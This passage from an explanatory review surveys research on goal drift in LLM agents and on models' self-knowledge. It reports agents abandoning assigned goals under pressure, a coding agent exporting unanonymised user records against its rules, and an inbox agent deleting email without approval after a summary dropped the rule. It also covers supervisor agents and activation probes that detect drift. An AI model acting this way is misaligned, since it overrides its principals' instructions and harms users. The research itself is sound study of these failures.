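Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated hedge fund. The system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, set a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Every quarter the agent received money and a list of stocks. The fast-growing companies were heavy emitters, so the agent couldn't pursue profit and low emissions together.

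One drift score compares each run with a run free of outside pressure. If, without that pressure, the agent puts 80 percent of its budget into stocks that fit its goal, but puts in only 60 percent in the run being scored, its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A second score measures failure to sell stocks that no longer fit the goal.

The pressure came from news of more successful rivals, complaints from pension funds and distracting questions from colleagues. Once an agent began to drift, it also received praise for its new direction. None of the messages contained an instruction to change its goal. With a prompt that stated only the goal, the models' drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for maximizing profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for minimizing emissions. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case.

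In a harder version, the agent was told to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards, mostly by keeping stocks they should have sold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs and was only slightly slow to sell.

The results suggest that agents drift because they copy the pattern of what they have already done, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift was much lower in nearly all cases, which suggests that the goal's distance in the past was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier messages with random strings, drift rose with the number of such messages.

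*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025. The newer models hardly drifted under pressure alone. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

Agents drifted less in a second simulation, where they set the order in which emergency room patients were seen. Their instructions put insured patients first, and the pressure to deviate came from reports of deaths among the critically ill. Most of the newer models followed their instructions. A low drift score therefore means only that an agent did what it was told, which here meant ignoring medical need.

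### Noticing drift and failing to notice it

In all these runs, the original goal was still in the prompt, so the agents had the information they needed to notice their drift. Arike and colleagues asked each agent at the end to state the goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, whereas GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, did so in a large majority of runs. The self-reports matched the agents' behavior, but that doesn't mean the agents had noticed a change. An agent that had noticed would mention both the original goal and its departure from it. Merely describing its recent purchases would also lead an agent to name the wrong goal, as it would anyone else who read the log.

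In the experiments by Menon and colleagues, agents often stated the right goal but failed to pursue it. One model, Qwen3-235B, correctly stated that it was in the profit phase and identified two poor performers as prime candidates for sale. It then kept them because nobody had ordered it to sell, although its prompt told it to reinvest money held in unsuitable stocks. Representing both the goal and the portfolio accurately was not enough to correct its behavior.

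In another of their experiments, a model managed the fund for profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt so that it appeared to have had an environmental goal all along. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept buying oil stocks, but the version that reasons in writing before it acts did notice the conflict. It wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" and decided to sell the stocks.

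Here the model reasoned explicitly about goal drift, but its conclusion was false, because it had followed its mandate until the researchers changed it. Its only record of the old instruction was the traces in its own earlier messages. It compared the goal in its prompt with the purchases in its log, much as Bem's bystander would, and didn't need a private memory of what it had been trying to do.

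Agents can also depart from an instruction knowingly. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule in the system prompt and 12 programming requests. Comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. GPT-5 mini's rule was to skip a security check to save time. It followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it broke the rule in every run. A second model checked the agent's messages for explicitly planned violations and found the same rise, which suggests that the agent represented the rule when it broke it.

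When the rule was reversed to require the security check, GPT-5 mini followed it. Under pressure, Grok Code Fast 1 exported user records without anonymising them, against its instructions, and told the user it had done so. Other violations occurred without pressure or any sign of a plan, and Saebo and colleagues suspect that the agents had just failed to follow the rule. A drift score alone doesn't show whether a violation was a lapse of this kind or a decision, and better self-monitoring might fix only the lapses.

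### When the written goal disappears

A long task can produce more text than a model can read at once. The software then compacts the conversation by replacing most of it with a summary. If the summary leaves out a rule, compaction has accidentally removed that rule from the agent's written record, as an ablation experiment would do deliberately.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that had to tidy an inbox but could delete email only with the user's approval. Before compaction, it made no unauthorised deletions in 100 sessions. After compaction, it made them in 30, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the rule. When the user's next message restated the rule, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell to 13. The 100 sessions came from only 20 random starting points, so they aren't independent, but the direction of the effect is clear.

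The agent's restraint thus depended heavily on the text, and it had no lasting internal record to rely on when the text was gone. It could not have noticed that it was breaking the rule, because it no longer had the rule to compare its actions with. Restating the rule prevented more than half of the violations, so a written record can often substitute for an internal one. This suggests that an agent can check itself without first storing its goal internally, though it may still need to represent the goal while it checks.

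The 13 remaining violations show that having a rule in the text doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found similar limits when they reminded models of their goals. The models played customers who wanted, for example, to change a flight. At each turn, Dongre and colleagues compared the probabilities q that the model gave to possible next tokens with the probabilities p from GPT-4.1, which served as a reference:

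D = Σ q log(q/p).

D is 0 when the two agree exactly. It levelled off during the conversations, and reminders at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the level. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6. Drift sometimes resumed after a reminder.

Dongre and colleagues also found that lower values of D tended to follow high ones, which they interpret as a restoring force. Random variation around a fixed level produces the same pattern, since a more ordinary value is likely to follow an unusually high one. The pattern therefore doesn't by itself show that a model notices its drift and corrects it.

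Summaries preserve some kinds of instruction much better than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 user instructions from 44 real sessions. Compaction lost 6.2 percent of those about what to build, 35.9 percent of those about how to work, and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can partly work out what it is building from the unfinished product, but the product does not show what the agent was told not to do. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per compaction and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51, although the models were told to include constraints in the summary. Ethical constraints are therefore especially at risk, because many of them are prohibitions.

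A summary can also alter the information it keeps. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary restates the agent's situation in a new voice, which can change what seems settled and how much caution seems necessary. An agent that checks its conduct against the altered record will find nothing wrong. Some software tells the agent that it is reading a summary, which gives it a reason to check the original if it can.

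One way around this is to have ordinary code store the goal. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, built a game-playing agent with a conventional program that stored and enforced its plan. The agent's abandonment score was 0 with this store and 1, the maximum, without it. But the agent without the store never saw the plan it was scored against, which Arjmandi's program compiled in the background. The result therefore mostly shows that an agent doesn't follow a plan it hasn't seen, rather than that it needs a stored record to keep to its plan. The comparison also comes from one game, the score was defined in only two of the three runs without the store, and no agent completed a level.

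*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns the checking to a second, specially trained agent instead. Drift is hard to catch as it happens because each step looks reasonable by itself, and it becomes visible only over many steps. A supervisor that has the goal and the log can look for drift without access to the agent's internal states.

### Signals of drift in the activations

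Activations can also reveal drift. Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), cited by Dongre and colleagues, tracked how a model's activations changed over a conversation to flag when it had probably strayed from its original task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applied probes to an agent navigating to a goal. One probe identified the agent's next move 66 percent of the time, but accuracy for the next five moves together was at most 7 percent. Another probe roughly estimated the length of the agent's route.

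The 66 percent figure comes from activations recorded after the agent had reasoned in writing, so the probe may partly have detected a move the agent had just written down. Even if it hadn't, these results would show only that the activations carry information, not that the agent uses it to check whether it is on course. An experimenter could test this by pushing the signal towards "lost" in an agent that is on course and seeing whether it stops to reread its instructions.

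### Predicting success at a task

Researchers can test whether an agent knows the limits of its abilities by comparing how well it expects to do with how well it does. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except within the Claude family.

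More evidence didn't reliably help models judge their own ability. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps, and models that reason at length did no better than the others. Some models became less overconfident after seeing their own failures earlier in the conversation, which improved their decisions considerably, but others didn't learn from the same kind of record.

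Yet all the models made roughly rational decisions, given their own estimates. Suppose a model gains 1 point if it succeeds at a task and loses 1 point if it fails, so the task is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 50 percent. A model that estimates its chance at 70 percent should accept. If its real chance is 40 percent, it will lose an average of 0.2 points per task, even though it reasoned soundly from its estimate. As far as their choices show, the models in this study represented their limits and reasoned about them, but the representation was wrong. Bad predictions of success are therefore not evidence that a model lacks a representation of its abilities.

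A model may judge its own ability better while doing a task than beforehand. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were a poor guide to how well they would do. But when the models made individual predictions, their more extreme probabilities tended to be more accurate. Rating skill in advance was also difficult because a model could do well on one question about a dataset and badly on another about the same data, and general expertise in the subject didn't explain the difference.

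### Models that don't know which model they are

*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports quick experiments from December 2026 on the newest Claude and OpenAI models. Each model was asked, with no system prompt, to guess which model it was, and could give several weighted guesses. The models could identify their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, for example) or their version (such as Opus 5 rather than Opus 5.5). This doesn't come up in the usual chat interface, because the system prompt gives the model's name.

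A model's not knowing its version number is weak evidence of poor self-knowledge. A company chooses that number, so a model could know exactly what it can do and still be unable to deduce the number.

In Variengien's second, more informative test, models had to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of ability from the research group Epoch AI. Recent models guessed too low, and Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself a score similar to Haiku 5.5's estimate for itself. Haiku is the small, cheap tier of the family, whereas *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 is one of the two models at the top of the index. Hong also found that neither of those two models met Epoch's standard for an employee on its real work tasks, so a model that underestimates its index score may not be underestimating its usefulness.

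Variengien then let the models use the web and coding tools freely to test themselves, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the change came from the models working out where their training data ended and concluding that they must have been released after that date. This may be partly because a model that solves a hard problem can't infer its index score without knowing how other models did on the same problem, though the models could have looked that up.

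Models' reports of what their training data covers are also unreliable. This matters to analysts who test trading strategies on past events, because a model that recalls the outcomes will appear to predict them. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) introduced FinDendro, a benchmark of 2,226 dated facts for measuring how accurate these reports are. GPT-5 answered 76 percent of the questions correctly but reported knowing only 38 percent of the facts. It answered correctly on 61 percent of the facts it reported not knowing.

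GPT-5 greatly understated what it knew, but if these figures describe the same set of answers, its claims still separated facts it was nearly certain to get right from facts it often got wrong. The facts it disclaimed would account for about 38 of the 76 percentage points (0.62 × 0.61). That leaves another 38 for the facts it claimed to know, so it must have been right about almost all of those. Models on the benchmark also overstated their knowledge, with claims that extended up to seven quarters past the point where their measured knowledge ended.

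*Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) reports an earlier experiment with a more favorable result. Models had to recall everything that a particular person had written. Large enough models with enough training recalled the right number of documents, and the paper concludes that they know how much they know about that person. But a model could get the number right without representing the total, by recalling documents until it can recall no more.

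### Why models misjudge themselves

A model may have no lasting picture of itself and may make up answers about itself from whatever the prompt suggests. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, found evidence that a model's self-description depends heavily on the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation. In eight small open models, the template made disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" more common and phrases such as "I feel" less common. In three of the models, Maczan found a direction in the activations that controlled the disclaimers, and adding it brought them back without the template. *The Artificial Self* describes AI identities as incoherent and malleable, and reports that telling an AI to identify with something else, such as its model family, can change its behaviour as much as giving it a new goal.

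A model whose self-descriptions change may still have an internal representation of itself, since people also describe themselves differently at work and at home. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested made choices that fitted their estimates of their own ability, which would be surprising if they made up a new estimate each time.

Variengien prefers a second explanation, that models learn what they are from text about other systems. Nearly all the text about AI in a new model's training data concerns its predecessors. This would explain why recent models rate themselves too low, why a strong model and a weaker one give themselves similar scores, and why the date of their training data affects their self-ratings. It also fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models predicted their own behavior no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. But it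 doesn't easily explain the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found, because descriptions of weaker systems should lead a model to underrate itself. That overconfidence may come from attempting the task, since Yax and colleagues found that models overrate answers they give consistently.

Finally, a model may contain accurate information about its abilities but not use it when describing itself. Miao and Ungar found this gap for single answers. It is harder to tell whether it exists for long tasks, because a probe may only have learned which tasks are hard for everyone. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) checks for this by recording an agent's activations after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns and testing whether a probe can distinguish between successful and failed runs of the same task. Task difficulty is the same for all of these runs,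 so a probe that succeeds must be detecting something about the particular run.

If such a probe predicted failure better than the agent's own forecast at the same moment, the agent would have information that its forecast didn't fully reflect. Steering would show whether that information has no effect on the forecast or too small an effect.

Different experiments would test the other two explanations. Developers could train a model to be much better at one kind of task without giving it any new text about AI. If its picture of itself comes from text, its estimate of its own ability should not rise until it is given an accurate description of models like itself. If it has no picture of itself, its estimates should vary with the wording of the question and the chat template, and should predict little about which tasks it accepts when failure has serious consequences.

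More than one explanation could be true of the same model. It might learn its version from the system prompt, judge its general ability from articles about older models, and estimate its chance of finishing the current task from its progress so far. A model with an outdated picture of its ability can still reason from it, like someone who has recovered from an injury and still turns down work they could now do. Such a model still represents its limits, though inaccurately, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that a system must represent its limits before it can reason about them.
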